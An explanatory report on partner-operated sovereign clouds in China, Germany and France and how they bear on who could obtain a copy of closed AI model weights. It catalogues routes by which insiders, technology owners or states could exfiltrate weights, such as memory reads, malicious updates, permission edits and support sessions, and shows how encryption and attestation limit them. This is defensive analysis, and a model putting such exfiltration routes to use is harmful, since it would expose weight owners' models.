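# Partner-operated sovereign clouds and the custody of AI model weights

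## Weights, roles and ways to reach them

A partner-operated sovereign cloud is a group of data centers in which one company runs cloud software licensed from another. The software's owner is usually American. The operator is usually local, always a separate legal entity, and employs the people who look after the machines. In France, S3NS, a subsidiary of the defence and electronics group Thales, runs Google's technology, and Bleu runs Microsoft's. Delos runs Microsoft's technology in Germany, and Oracle licenses its Alloy platform to partners. Governments and regulated businesses buy from these clouds mostly because they want modern computing services without giving an American company or court access to their records.

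AI developers now have a reason to care about partner-operated sovereign clouds. A company that sells access to a model without releasing its weights has to host the model somewhere, and some foreign customers want it on locally managed hardware in their own country. The customer wants to know who can read the data there, and the developer wants to know who could take a copy of the weights.

### What there is to take

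A language model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed series of multiplications and additions, and weights, which are the numbers used in those calculations. Training is the long and expensive process of adjusting the weights until the model gives good answers. The largest models in 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, also called parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these are called open weights. Others keep their weights secret, or closed, and sell access to the running model.

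Anyone who has the weights, the architecture and suitable chips can run the model. RAND, an American research institute, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would gain a "nearly unrestrained ability" to abuse them. Here, reaching the weights means obtaining a usable copy. A customer who queries the model hasn't reached them, nor has an engineer who can shut it down or someone who holds the encrypted files without the key.

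Model weights are a set of files, which makes them easier to secure than a laboratory's other secrets but also lets a thief take all of them at once. Training methods and design know-how are more scattered. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that they are held in source code, messages and people's heads. A brief conversation can give some of them away.

The owner of a model can't get a stolen copy of its weights back. A company that sells access to a closed model controls its use through the connection, by watching for abuse, refusing requests and closing accounts. It has no such connection to a copy on someone else's machines. The original stays where it was, so nothing is visibly missing, and the thief can make more copies before anyone starts looking. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) explains that many safeguards are in the weights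 themselves and that researchers have removed them by further training on relatively few examples. Somebody with the weights could therefore remove the safeguards and distribute the modified model. The owner's only help after a theft is that newer models eventually make the stolen one less interesting.

The size of model weights offers limited protection against copying. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A network link of 10 gigabits per second can transfer that in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes, and a pocket-sized portable drive can hold it.

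Real models are close to this example. *Kimi K3*, the description that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published with its open-weight model, gives a size of 2.8 trillion parameters. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or little more than half a byte per parameter. It can be this small because developers can round the parameters quite coarsely before the model's answers get worse. The same link would transfer the download in about 21 minutes.

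A terabyte is still a lot compared with a model's normal output. It equals half a billion answers of two kilobytes each, so a transfer of that size should stand out to anyone monitoring the network. But in a partner-operated cloud, the operator's employees monitor the network, and they may be the people the developer is worried about.

### Six roles

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties involved in running a model: the model's owner, the owner of the input data, and a service provider that supplies the computers. Ideally, none of them needs to trust the other two. A partner-operated cloud involves more than three parties, because several share the role of service provider.

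The weight owner trained the model and wants to keep its weights secret. The customer sends work to the model and wants that work kept private. The technology owner writes the cloud software, licenses it and supplies new versions. The operator runs the cloud day to day. Its staff install the servers, hold the administrator accounts and fix faults at any hour. The key holder decides when an encryption key may be used. This role can belong to the operator, the customer, the weight owner or an outside firm, and the choice is important. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the chipmaker's guide for running secret models on other people's machines, separates the operator from the key holder. The operator keeps the service available and should not have access to unencrypted weights, while a separate authority releases the keys and by default does not administer the machines.

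The sixth party is the host state, the government of the territory where the machines stand. It can license a data center, inspect it, give orders to the companies inside and, at the extreme, take the place over. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the choice of host accordingly, asking which assets and workloads can go to which jurisdictions and on what conditions. Host states don't all get the same deal. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from a research center at Georgetown University, finds that the American AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates vary a good deal in how much operational control stays in American hands. (The technology owner's home government has a hold as well, but it works through the company and not through the territory.)

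In an ordinary American cloud abroad, one company holds most of these roles. When a European company rents machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a European data center, AWS is the technology owner because it develops the cloud platform, and the operator because it patches the systems and monitors the network. Unless the customer arranges something else, AWS is also the key holder, because the encryption keys sit in devices that it "owns and manages", according to the *External key stores* page of its technical manual. The customer writes the rules about who may use a key, but AWS's machines enforce them. When Google runs its own Gemini models in its own cloud, Google holds all three roles and also owns the weights, which never leave the company.

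This concentration is fairly convenient for a weight owner, who has one contract to enforce and at most one outside company to vet. But it is the main problem for a foreign health ministry that needs to store patient records.

### Seven ways to reach the weights

The simplest way to get a usable copy of the weights is to read them from storage. Weights are stored on disks, in backups and in snapshots of entire machines, and someone who manages the storage system can copy any of these. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that careless backups can undo every other protection.

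The next way to reach the weights is to read the memory of a running machine, which holds them while the model is in use. The hypervisor, the program that divides one physical server into several virtual ones, can ordinarily read the memory of all of them, and so can whoever controls it. Some companies restrict their own staff's access to this memory. AWS designed its Nitro servers to shut operators out entirely, and a third party has reviewed the design, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders generally find such restrictions hard to verify.

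Someone in the room can also pull out a disk, attach a probe to the wiring between processor and memory, or swap a part for a doctored one. That person is usually the operator's technician, but doesn't have to be. The RAND catalogue of attacks, excerpted by Nevo in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, ranges from simple physical access to armed break-in and military takeover.

Nobody has to be present to send a software update. Cloud software changes constantly, and a new version can include a few lines that copy memory elsewhere. This route is open primarily to the technology owner, but also to anyone who has broken into the systems it uses to build releases.

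An attacker can reach weights by abusing sign-in or key systems. Every cloud has a control plane, the software that creates, configures and commands its machines, and people sign in to use it. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker takes over the administrator account of a weight owner that uses AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in the storage area and the key that protects them in the key system. The attacker lacks permission to use the key, but an administrator can edit permissions, so the attacker adds that permission and can then read the weights without breaking the encryption.

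A support session starts when the operator finds a genuine fault it can't repair and calls the technology owner. The owner's engineer then gets a temporary connection or asks for a diagnostic file. The connection may allow more access than the repair requires, and the file may contain a dump of whatever was in memory when the fault occurred.

A legal order differs from direct copying because a court or ministry makes a company use access it already has. If the company cannot obtain the weights, it cannot hand them over.

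Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the firm that helped write the RAND report, puts the number of attack vectors in RAND's catalogue at 38, far more than seven. Much of the difference is recruitment. The catalogue includes bribery, extortion and planting a job candidate, which are all ways of getting hold of a person who already has one of the seven kinds of access.

### Encryption at rest and the outside key

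Clouds protect stored files with encryption at rest, and the usual method is envelope encryption, which uses two layers of keys. AWS explains it well in the blog post that introduced its external key service. To protect a file, a storage service requests a new data key from the key management system and encrypts the file with it. The key management system also encrypts, or "wraps", the data key with a master key. The service then discards the plain data key and can store the wrapped one beside the encrypted file, since neither is usable without the master key.

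The master key is stored in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses its keys without revealing them. To open the file, the service sends the wrapped data key to the HSM, gets the plain data key back and decrypts the file with it. The service uses two layers of keys because an HSM would be too slow to process a terabyte of weights. With two layers, the HSM handles only the data key, which is a few dozen bytes long.

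These measures work well against a stolen disk or a copied backup, but they do little against an operator that runs the HSM and sets its permissions. To address this, AWS sells an external key store, which lets the customer keep the master key in its own HSM, outside AWS's data centers. AWS must send a request there each time it needs to wrap or unwrap a data key, and the customer can log every request and refuse any of them. The arrangement encrypts twice, once with a key inside AWS and once with the customer's, so neither side can decrypt alone.

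If a weight owner likewise holds the master key for weights in a foreign cloud, does that keep the weights secret from the operator?

The weights are not encrypted while a model is in use, because the chips multiply the customer's input by them and need the actual numbers to do so. A model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token requires loading the entire set of parameters through memory again, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026). Some designs use only part of the weights for each token, but that part keeps changing, so all of them have to be available. There are ways to compute on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that these could not yet handle the scale and speed that large models demand. The weights therefore stay unencrypted in memory for as long as the model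 is in service, which may be months for a commercial model. On an ordinary server, the hypervisor, the host's operating system or a person with physical access can read them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

The outside key holder has an off switch, and AWS itself calls the external connection a "kill switch", but it works with a delay. AWS's *How unusable KMS keys affect data keys* gives the example of a customer who attaches an encrypted disk to a running machine. The key system unwraps the data key, and the unencrypted data key stays in the server's hardware for as long as the disk remains attached, as AWS's *How Amazon EBS encryption works* confirms. If the customer then disables the master key, the machine goes on reading and writing because it no longer needs that key. The disk becomes unusable only after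 someone detaches it, because attempts to attach it again fail.

For weights, the delay matters less than whether the operator has already copied them. An operator that has read the weights out of memory still has them after the weight owner turns off the key. In *AWS KMS XKS SoftHSM*, the blogger jeremylem (2026) writes that external keys don't protect any kind of data against a provider that keeps what it has legitimately decrypted, and that a court can compel a provider to produce data keys it has kept. This is one person's blog, but the conclusion follows from AWS's description of how the keys move.

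An outside key holder may be unable to tell which requests to refuse, because a request from a server that the operator has tampered with can look identical to one from a properly run server. Requests from AWS's external key service identify the requesting account and the requested key, but not the software that will receive the key or who else can read that machine's memory.

### Confidential computing and attestation

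Confidential computing supplies the missing information and a safe place for the key. It relies on features built into the chips. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor doesn't have, and it detects attempts to alter that memory. The operator can still start and stop the machine but sees only encrypted contents. Language models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to cover those too. On recent NVIDIA hardware, the GPU starts in a protected mode, and its traffic with the main processor and other GPUs is encrypted.

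The second ingredient is attestation. As the protected machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it is loading, called a measurement, which changes if anyone alters a single character. The hardware signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. Someone elsewhere can then check the signature and compare the measurement with the expected one to know which software is running, without taking the operator's word for it.

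Put together with envelope encryption, the procedure in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design goes as follows.

1. The weight owner encrypts the weights and delivers them. The operator stores the encrypted files like any others.
2. The operator starts the protected machine, which generates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private. The private one never leaves it.
3. The hardware signs a statement that contains the software's measurement and the temporary public key, and the machine sends this statement to the key system along with the wrapped data key.
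4. The key system checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved software.
5. If both are in order, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the temporary public key and sends it back.
6. The protected machine recovers the data key, and decrypts the weights inside its own memory.

The temporary keys prevent the operator from copying the data key on its way into the protected machine. Every message to and from that machine passes through the operator's equipment, so the keys are used to encrypt what the operator carries. Gekker and colleagues conclude that owners of closed weights can run them on hardware they do not own and still keep control of them.

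Speed is mostly no longer an objection. Asad and Grunseid ran the same models on the same server with the protection switched on and off. The protection reduced throughput by about 1 to 3 percent when they configured the software well, and by 30 to 40 percent when they configured it poorly. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, and they measured only the slowdown, not whether the protection works. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports an overhead below 7 percent for most queries on the previous generation of NVIDIA chips.

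Whether it holds depends on the chips, and current designs do not fully defend against physical attacks or side channels (clues, such as timing, that leak from a computation). It also depends on who controls the list of approved software in step 4. If the key system is the cloud's own, an intruder with administrator rights can edit the list, as in the case of the stolen AWS account. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would remove that risk by having the weight owner run a key system on its own machine, though they acknowledge that building one well is not easy. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key system disconnected except when a machine has to load the weights.

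*A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026), by Trail of Bits, a security firm that audits such systems, describes an insider who leaves the approved software unchanged, so every check succeeds, but uses a separate permission to request the key directly from the key service. A rule that forbids all changes to permissions would help. But the key's owner can ask AWS support to restore the default rules, so the protection also depends on how AWS checks who is asking, which the post's author does not know.

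The approved software is another possible route to the weights, because it has to handle them unencrypted. Attestation proves that the expected program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the operator builds the program, the weight owner cannot be sure that it contains no function that releases the weights. They propose letting each party inspect the source code and build the program independently, then compare results.

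The table sets the seven ways against the three arrangements. It assumes in the last column that the weight owner controls the key system.

| Way to reach the weights | Master key inside the cloud | Master key outside, no attestation | Key release tied to attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading storage | Closed to those who can't use the key | Closed if the key holder refuses the request | Closed |
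| Reading a running machine's memory | Open | Open | Closed to administrators |
| Touching the hardware | Stolen disks useless, running machines open | Stolen disks useless, running machines open | Harder, not closed |
| Sending a software update | Open | Open | Altered software gets no key unless the weight owner approves it |
| Abusing sign-in or key systems | Open | Narrower: the key holder can log and refuse | Depends on who can edit the approved list |
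| Using a support session | Open | Open | Memory closed to ordinary support tools |
| Serving a legal order | The operator can comply | The operator can comply while the model runs | The operator has little to hand over, the weight owner still does |

In every column, the operator can still stop the model from running. NVIDIA says the operator can delete the workload, block the network or decline to run the model.

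### Data sovereignty against weight custody

Sovereign clouds are designed for customers who worry about the company that owns the technology. A local company that foreign authorities cannot easily compel runs the machines day to day and often holds the keys. This makes sense for a hospital's records, because the hospital has more reason to trust a supervised local firm than a distant one.

For closed weights, the same step can make matters worse. The local company's staff now work next to machines with the weights in memory, and the local government can give that company orders. The technology owner may also still have a way to reach the weights if it writes the updates. *DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a company that promotes distributed computing, separates properties that the word "sovereign" tends to blur. Data residency means that the data stay in the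 country. Administrative sovereignty means that a chosen institution controls the operator, the keys and the access rules. Execution confidentiality means that the people who run the machines can't read what the machines compute. If a cloud has the first two but not the third, the local administrators can see everything unencrypted. A customer who chose those administrators may accept this, but the weight owner didn't choose them.

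Several sources consider the conflict solved, or at least solvable, because confidential computing protects both the weights and users' data. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a thief would have to break the same protections to get the weights as to get users' queries. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the aim as keeping weights from the cloud's operators and inputs from the model's provider. In NVIDIA's proposed design for customers' own premises, the model provider alone controls the weights, and the customer decides which data go in and where the answers go. These protections are compatible because data and weights can have different keys, each held by its owner.

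They are right about reading memory, but there is still a dispute over who controls the one program that handles both the weights and the customer's data unencrypted. If the weight owner alone approves that program, the customer must again trust a foreign company with its data. *From Models to Services* observes that the hardware protects customers only when the provider is willing to let them verify it. If the operator alone approves the program, the weight owner must trust the operator with the weights. If both must approve it, every new version needs two signatures, including urgent repairs at weekends.

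A weight owner that wants to keep its weights secret has to control, from abroad, which machines get the key, so it can also withhold the key from all of them. Hardware can't solve this problem. The model would keep running for a while, as in AWS's example of the disk, until a server restarted and couldn't get the key. Governments turned to sovereign clouds partly to end this kind of dependence on a foreign company.

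## Licensed clouds in China and the German data trustee

By 2016, Microsoft and Amazon were letting local companies run or guard parts of their clouds, long before foreign customers began asking for closed AI models on local machines. Chinese law effectively required these arrangements, but Microsoft chose to set one up in Germany, hoping to win over businesses that wanted its software but didn't want an American company to have free access to their files.

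### Azure and Amazon's cloud in China

A company needs a telecommunications permit to sell cloud services in China, and only locally registered companies with less than 50 percent foreign investment can apply for one. Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for business customers, gives this as the reason Microsoft doesn't run its Azure cloud there itself. Microsoft licenses the technology to 21Vianet, a Chinese data center company, whose subsidiary Shanghai Blue Cloud runs the service and signs the contracts. In August 2017, 21Vianet also obtained a newly required license for cloud services, according to Microsoft.

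In a statement that appears in Fox Business' *Amazon to Sell Part of Its Cloud Business in China*, AWS said that Chinese law forbids non-Chinese companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology.

AWS's Beijing partner, Sinnet, had operated the service since August 2016, according to techpartner.news' *Amazon Web Services sells China assets to local partner* (2017). In November 2017 Sinnet agreed to buy the hardware too, for up to 2 billion yuan, or about $300 million. Its stock exchange filing mentioned servers and other "operational assets" without listing them, the Taipei Times (2017) reported. The sale was to take place in stages, according to Jiang's *Amazon Sells AWS Assets in China to Comply With Chinese Law* (2017). AWS denied selling its Chinese business. It had sold "certain physical infrastructure assets" and kept the intellectual property, according to Fortune's *Amazon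 Is Selling Its Cloud Services in China to a Local Partner* (2017). A second Chinese company, NWCD, operates Amazon's other region in China.

Sinnet ran servers that belonged to Amazon for about fifteen months, then began to buy them. The sale probably changed little about who could read the data on them, since Sinnet's staff already had physical access. But a server's owner decides what happens to its disks when it wears out, so Sinnet took over that decision from Amazon for the servers it bought.

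Microsoft's position on hardware is vaguer. Its playbook refers to "21Vianet's data centers" in China and "Microsoft's datacenters" elsewhere, which shows who has the buildings but not necessarily who paid for the servers inside.

The playbook treats Microsoft's global and Chinese clouds as separate, each with its own user directory, so a company that uses both has to copy its staff list into each. A company can also invite someone with a global account into the Chinese cloud as a guest and choose their permissions. Microsoft describes the Chinese cloud as physically separate too, which suggests that it has its own control plane, where a Microsoft administrator's usual account has no powers. The Chinese cloud isn't air-gapped, however, and customers can connect it to systems abroad over the public internet or through a line from a licensed Chinese carrier.

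Azure customers in China need a legal entity on the mainland, and they sign their contract with 21Vianet. An American AI laboratory that wanted to rent machines there would have to set up a Chinese company before uploading any files, or leave the hosting to someone else.

The documentation is less clear about what Microsoft's engineers may do during a support case. The playbook says flatly that Microsoft has no access to customer data in 21Vianet's cloud. It also says that companies with the top support plans will hear from a senior engineer of "the technology licensor", which is Microsoft. Both can be true, because an engineer can give advice over the phone without seeing any data. But Microsoft's security documentation for Azure in China says that its operations and support staff have no access "by default", and describes temporary access for support cases that require it. That passage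 may be left over from the manual for the global cloud. If it is accurate, "no access" means no permanent access, and an owner of model weights would want to know who approves temporary access.

Microsoft could also reach data through a software update, unless 21Vianet inspects each new version closely enough to find a few hostile lines of code. 21Vianet runs software that Microsoft writes, so new versions have to come from Microsoft, whoever installs them. The same applies to Amazon and its partners. This is an inference from the license, not evidence that either company has ever used an update in this way.

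### Closed models in the Chinese regions

It isn't quite clear from the public record on Microsoft's Chinese cloud whether an American developer would trust a Chinese operator with closed weights. The cloud seems a good test case because Microsoft sells access through Azure to the models of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

In 2024 OpenAI blocked direct access to its models from China. The block didn't apply to Azure customers there, as PYMNTS's *Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models* reported. Some months later Microsoft ended subscriptions for individuals in mainland China and kept the service for enterprise customers only. Feng's *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China* attributes the change to local regulation.

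These decisions were about who could send queries. A business in Shanghai can query a model on a server in another country without any Chinese operator having access to the weights, so neither the exemption for Azure customers nor the later restriction implies that 21Vianet ever had OpenAI's models on its machines.

Microsoft offers some of its own AI in the Chinese cloud. Its list of differences between the Chinese and global services includes a speech service, which needs trained models to work. If that service runs entirely inside the physically separate Chinese cloud, the weights of those models are presumably there too, on machines that 21Vianet administers. Microsoft may be comfortable with this because a speech recognizer would be worth much less to a thief than one of OpenAI's large language models. Even if the speech models are there, that is not evidence that Microsoft would send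 OpenAI's models too.

### Microsoft's German trustee

Microsoft announced its German cloud in November 2015 and opened it the following year, with data centers in Magdeburg and Frankfurt. Microsoft was to build, pay for and operate them (Cherry, 2015, *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns*). T-Systems, a Deutsche Telekom subsidiary, took on a new role as "data trustee". Microsoft would supply operational and technical support, while T-Systems would control access to customers' data and supervise access to the machines that held it (Deutsche Telekom, 2015). Customers signed Microsoft's usual contract and an amendment appointing the trustee.

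T-Systems therefore had a narrower role than 21Vianet, which is a full operator. Microsoft ran the cloud, but the trustee had to perform or supervise any task that required access to customer data or the infrastructure it was on. In some cases the customer could do this instead, a Microsoft spokesperson said in E-Commerce Times' *Microsoft Hands Cloud Data Control to German Trustee*.

The US Department of Justice was then trying to make Microsoft hand over emails from a server in Ireland, and one security specialist told the E-Commerce Times that the dispute may have contributed to Microsoft's decision. If Microsoft couldn't open German data without a German company's permission, an American warrant addressed to Microsoft might not be enough to get it. The trustee would also manage governments' requests for data, but Cherry warned that no American or European court had tested the model.

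Ralf Wigand of Microsoft's German branch described the strict procedure for access in a Microsoft blog post. A Microsoft engineer who needed to look inside a customer's failed database, for example, had no standing permission to do so and could not grant themselves access. The engineer had to send T-Systems a request with a reason connected to running the service, such as an incident or a support case. The request also had to specify which part of the system the engineer wanted to see and for how long.

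If T-Systems agreed, it opened only the part in question, and one of its employees watched the engineer work. The system automatically withdrew the permission when the time was up. It kept a log of the process in an area that Microsoft couldn't access, so Microsoft couldn't alter the log afterwards. Customers could use their own data without going through this process.

T-Systems also had to approve each visit to the data centers, and its staff accompanied Microsoft's employees and subcontractors throughout.

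Wigand also addressed the risk of access through digital certificates, which machines in a cloud use to prove their identity to one another and to encrypt what they send. A company that can issue its own certificates could pass off a machine as a legitimate service and receive data intended for that service. Microsoft therefore gave up the power to issue certificates in the German cloud, and an outside certification authority had to approve each new one.

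These controls covered people much more thoroughly than software. Microsoft still wrote the programs that the German machines ran, presumably including much of the system that enforced T-Systems' decisions. Nextcloud's *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction* raised the possibility that a foreign government could compel Microsoft to build a back door into that software. Nextcloud sells a competing product, but its point is fair. *Germany’s ‘sovereign cloud’ is coming* (Meyer, 2021) reports that when T-Systems planned a cloud with Google in 2021, the terms allowed T-Systems to examine software updates before they went live.

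Supervision also had a practical weakness. The T-Systems employee watching a session had to understand what an engineer from the company that wrote the software was doing.

### Why the German cloud closed

Microsoft stopped accepting new customers for the trustee cloud and adding services to it in August 2018, less than two years after opening it. It said that customers' needs had shifted and that the cloud's isolation limited the "flexibility and consistency" it could offer them. Existing customers still got security updates. In September 2020 Microsoft said it would close the service on October 29, 2021, according to its *Welcome to Azure Germany*. It directed customers to new German data centers on its ordinary global network.

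Others gave blunter explanations. Meyer reports that the German version received updates later than the standard Azure cloud, cost more and was reportedly harder to use. Nextcloud's post quotes the German newspaper Handelsblatt, which put the extra cost at 25 percent and Microsoft's losses at more than 100 million euros. Handelsblatt also described regular server failures, and delays and crashes when companies tried to connect to subsidiaries in Asia. Nextcloud competes with Microsoft and had a motive to repeat such criticism, but Meyer also reports the higher price, and Microsoft's announcement named the cloud's isolation as a limitation.

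The Chinese cloud is isolated too, and Microsoft acknowledges that it still lacks some features of the global one. It has survived, probably because its customers have fewer alternatives. A company that needs Azure on servers inside mainland China has to buy it from 21Vianet. German customers could move to Microsoft's cheaper and more complete service in Ireland or the Netherlands, and too few of them seem to have thought the trustee's extra protection was worth its price.

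### Who gained access and who lost it

The table compares the three arrangements. The entries marked "inferred" follow from each company's role and are not documented policy.

| | Azure in China | AWS in Beijing | Azure in Germany, 2016–2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology owner | Microsoft | Amazon | Microsoft |
| Operator | 21Vianet | Sinnet | Microsoft, with T-Systems performing or supervising work that touched data |
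| Hardware owner | 21Vianet has the data centers, servers unclear | Sinnet, for what it bought from 2017 | Microsoft (inferred) |
| What the technology owner could still use | Software updates (inferred), possibly support sessions | Software updates (inferred) | Supervised sessions, software updates (inferred) |
| What the local company could use | Storage, running machines and the control plane (inferred) | The same (inferred) | Control over permissions and entry to the buildings |

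In China, Chinese companies operate the machines instead of the American ones. That satisfies the law, but it would be a poor arrangement for a laboratory with closed weights. On a server without confidential computing, 21Vianet's administrators could read a model out of memory. The playbook says that 21Vianet restricts its staff's access to customer data and that independent auditors check its practices. A weight owner would have to rely on those restrictions, while Microsoft, the company it would probably know best, could see little or nothing of what happened inside the cloud.

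Microsoft gave up less control to the local company under the German design than under the Chinese one. It could still access the machines, but only with permission and under supervision. If Microsoft had hosted its own closed model there, it would have needed a German escort to repair the server that held the weights.

T-Systems, the trustee, controlled the permissions, and Wigand's post describes no outside party that had to approve or monitor how its employees used them. An employee might therefore have been able to grant access to the weights without asking anyone. Microsoft still ran the data centers, however, and might have noticed a terabyte of data leaving. In 21Vianet's cloud, the people best placed to notice would work for 21Vianet. The later Microsoft-licensed clouds, Delos and Bleu, are closer to the Chinese design in this respect because a local company operates them.

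## S3NS, Google technology run by Thales

S3NS runs a Google cloud in France much as 21Vianet runs a Microsoft cloud in China. S3NS also inspects Google's updates before installing them.

S3NS sells this cloud as PREMI3NS. (Its other product, CRYPT3NS, adds encryption and location controls to ordinary Google regions, where Google still runs the machines.) As with Microsoft's German trustee, customers pay extra for the separation. Bada (2026), in *« Nous devons respecter les lois américaines »*, puts the surcharge at 15 to 20 percent over the same services on Google's public cloud and reports more than 130 customers, including the electricity company EDF.

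### Thales in control, Google with a minority stake

Thales and Google set up S3NS in 2022. That July, the French member of parliament Philippe Latombe noted in a written question to the government, *Offre Google Cloud-Thales*, that the supposed joint venture still had only one shareholder, Thales, and capital of €10,000. He asked how much of it Google would eventually own. If Google controlled the company in practice, it would fall under the Cloud Act, a 2018 American law that lets US authorities demand data from American companies wherever the servers are.

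The best public figure for Google's stake in S3NS is an analyst's estimate, not a number from a company filing. In *S3NS & Sovereignty*, industry analyst Nick Patience (2026) writes that Google is "thought to hold about 20%". Thales' press release *S3NS announces SecNumCloud qualification for PREMI3NS, its trusted cloud offering* describes S3NS as "fully controlled by Thales". Both statements can be true because Thales can fully control the company without owning all of it.

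In June 2023, the government's reply to Latombe set out the ownership limits in SecNumCloud, the French security qualification for cloud services. No single shareholder based outside the European Union may hold more than 24 percent of the operator's capital or votes, directly or indirectly, so a 20 percent stake is below that limit. Together, such shareholders may hold no more than 39 percent, and they may not have a veto or the right to appoint most of the board.

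An owner of model weights has less reason to care about Google's shares in S3NS than about who has an account on the machines. Shares bring dividends, votes and perhaps a board seat, none of which gives access to a server. The limits on foreign shareholding stop American or Chinese investors from controlling the operator, but they do not protect an American laboratory from Thales, the operator's French parent.

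S3NS employs nearly 200 people in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*, an article based on an interview with S3NS technical and security director Victor Vuillard. Only S3NS employees run PREMI3NS. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* reports that the data centers are in the Paris region and that S3NS screens its operators with unusual care. Presumably only some of the 200 have administrator rights, so a weight owner would have to trust a fairly small group.

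### What SecNumCloud requires

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, qualified PREMI3NS on 17 December 2025 under version 3.2 of SecNumCloud. Patience counts 276 requirements in 15 chapters, and ANSSI's head cites 1,200 control points.

Many of the requirements are stricter versions of ordinary good practice: separate systems for separate purposes, encryption nearly everywhere, constant monitoring, regular penetration tests and recovery plans. ANSSI also examines who the cloud's administrators are, where they work, whether they use isolated computers, and what subcontractors do. More unusually, the service must operate under European law and be structured to protect it from the laws of other countries.

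ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d’un service* (2025) names the provider as Thales Cloud Sécurisé, the company behind the S3NS brand. The decision covers three kinds of service: rented machines, ready-made platforms such as databases, and containers, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. It is valid for three years, with a yearly audit, and attests that the service offers protection from non-European law.

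France requires its public bodies to use qualified clouds for sensitive data, and Thales says no other European country does. The rule gives S3NS an advantage that Microsoft's German trustee cloud lacked, because French ministries must choose a qualified provider for their sensitive records.

The qualification covers only the services that ANSSI examined. Hosting an application on a qualified cloud doesn't make the application qualified, as Le Monde Informatique's *Adopt AI* (2026) points out in a report on IBM's plan to offer its maintenance software, which includes AI functions, on PREMI3NS. Likewise, if an AI laboratory rented machines there and sold access to its model, ANSSI would have checked the cloud but not the model service.

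An American laboratory probably couldn't get its own service qualified either, because its shareholders would exceed the limits on non-European ownership. A French ministry that needed a qualified model service would therefore have to buy it from a European operator such as S3NS, which would run the model and hold the weights on its machines.

### What the head of the agency does and doesn't promise

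Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 30 April 2026 that SecNumCloud doesn't forbid foreign technology, which is unavoidable in cloud software, but requires a European provider to control it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 35*, 2026). He called the qualification the strongest guarantee now available against the effects of foreign law. He said this held for S3NS as well as for clouds that present themselves as purely European, which also contain American components.

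Strubel said such an arrangement protects against a foreign authority accessing the data and against a "kill switch", an order from a foreign government to turn the service off. Google can't turn off machines it doesn't run, so PREMI3NS would keep working after such an order.

Strubel told the inquiry that nobody has an answer to a general loss of American technology, and that the situation would quickly become untenable if Europe stopped receiving updates. According to Bada, Thales claims it could keep its own cloud systems running for up to 12 months without updates. S3NS and Google are also listing the software that the platform depends on, so that S3NS can look for replacements, preferably open source.

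Both may be right, because a cloud can keep running while becoming less secure. Strubel put the number of newly published software flaws at 50,000 a year. After some months without security patches, PREMI3NS would contain known flaws that outsiders could use to reach anything stored there, including model weights.

French competitors have pointed to the same weakness. Philippe Miltin heads Outscale, whose cloud has been qualified since 2019 and uses software the company developed itself. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026), Miltin says that the first qualification of a hybrid offer shifted the debate toward technological dependence and the risk of a break in service. Outscale would gain from such a debate, but S3NS itself doesn't claim full independence. Its president, Hélène Bringer, prefers the word "trusted" to "sovereign", and told LeMagIT, the French trade publication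 that Bada uses as a source, that the company is not sovereign in hardware.

Strubel also told the inquiry that no purely technical measure deals with foreign legal powers, and that encryption doesn't protect data from the Cloud Act. He proposes having a different company run the machines.

### The parts of Google Cloud Dedicated

PREMI3NS is built on Google Cloud Dedicated, a version of Google's cloud for outside operators. Google calls each installation a "universe", meaning a complete cloud that can work without the others. Google Cloud divides the design into five parts.

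The first is separate infrastructure. PREMI3NS shares no servers, storage or network with Google's public cloud. An intruder in the public cloud can't move from there into PREMI3NS, and a Google administrator's usual account has no privileges there. It is less clear who paid for the equipment. Patience calls it "dedicated Google infrastructure", which may mean that Google designed the machines or that it owns them.

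The second part is the security-critical systems, which only the partner controls. They include identity management, which records who may do what, authentication, which verifies the identity of people and machines, and the roots of trust, the few keys and certificates on which trust in all the others depends. The operator can approve new certificates in Google's design, whereas Microsoft's German cloud required the approval of an outside authority.

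The third part is the boundary proxy, a checkpoint on the only route between Google and the partner's cloud. The partner must review and approve everything before it passes in either direction. Software updates enter through the proxy. Outgoing traffic probably includes fault reports and performance figures, which Google's engineers need in order to repair software they can't see running.

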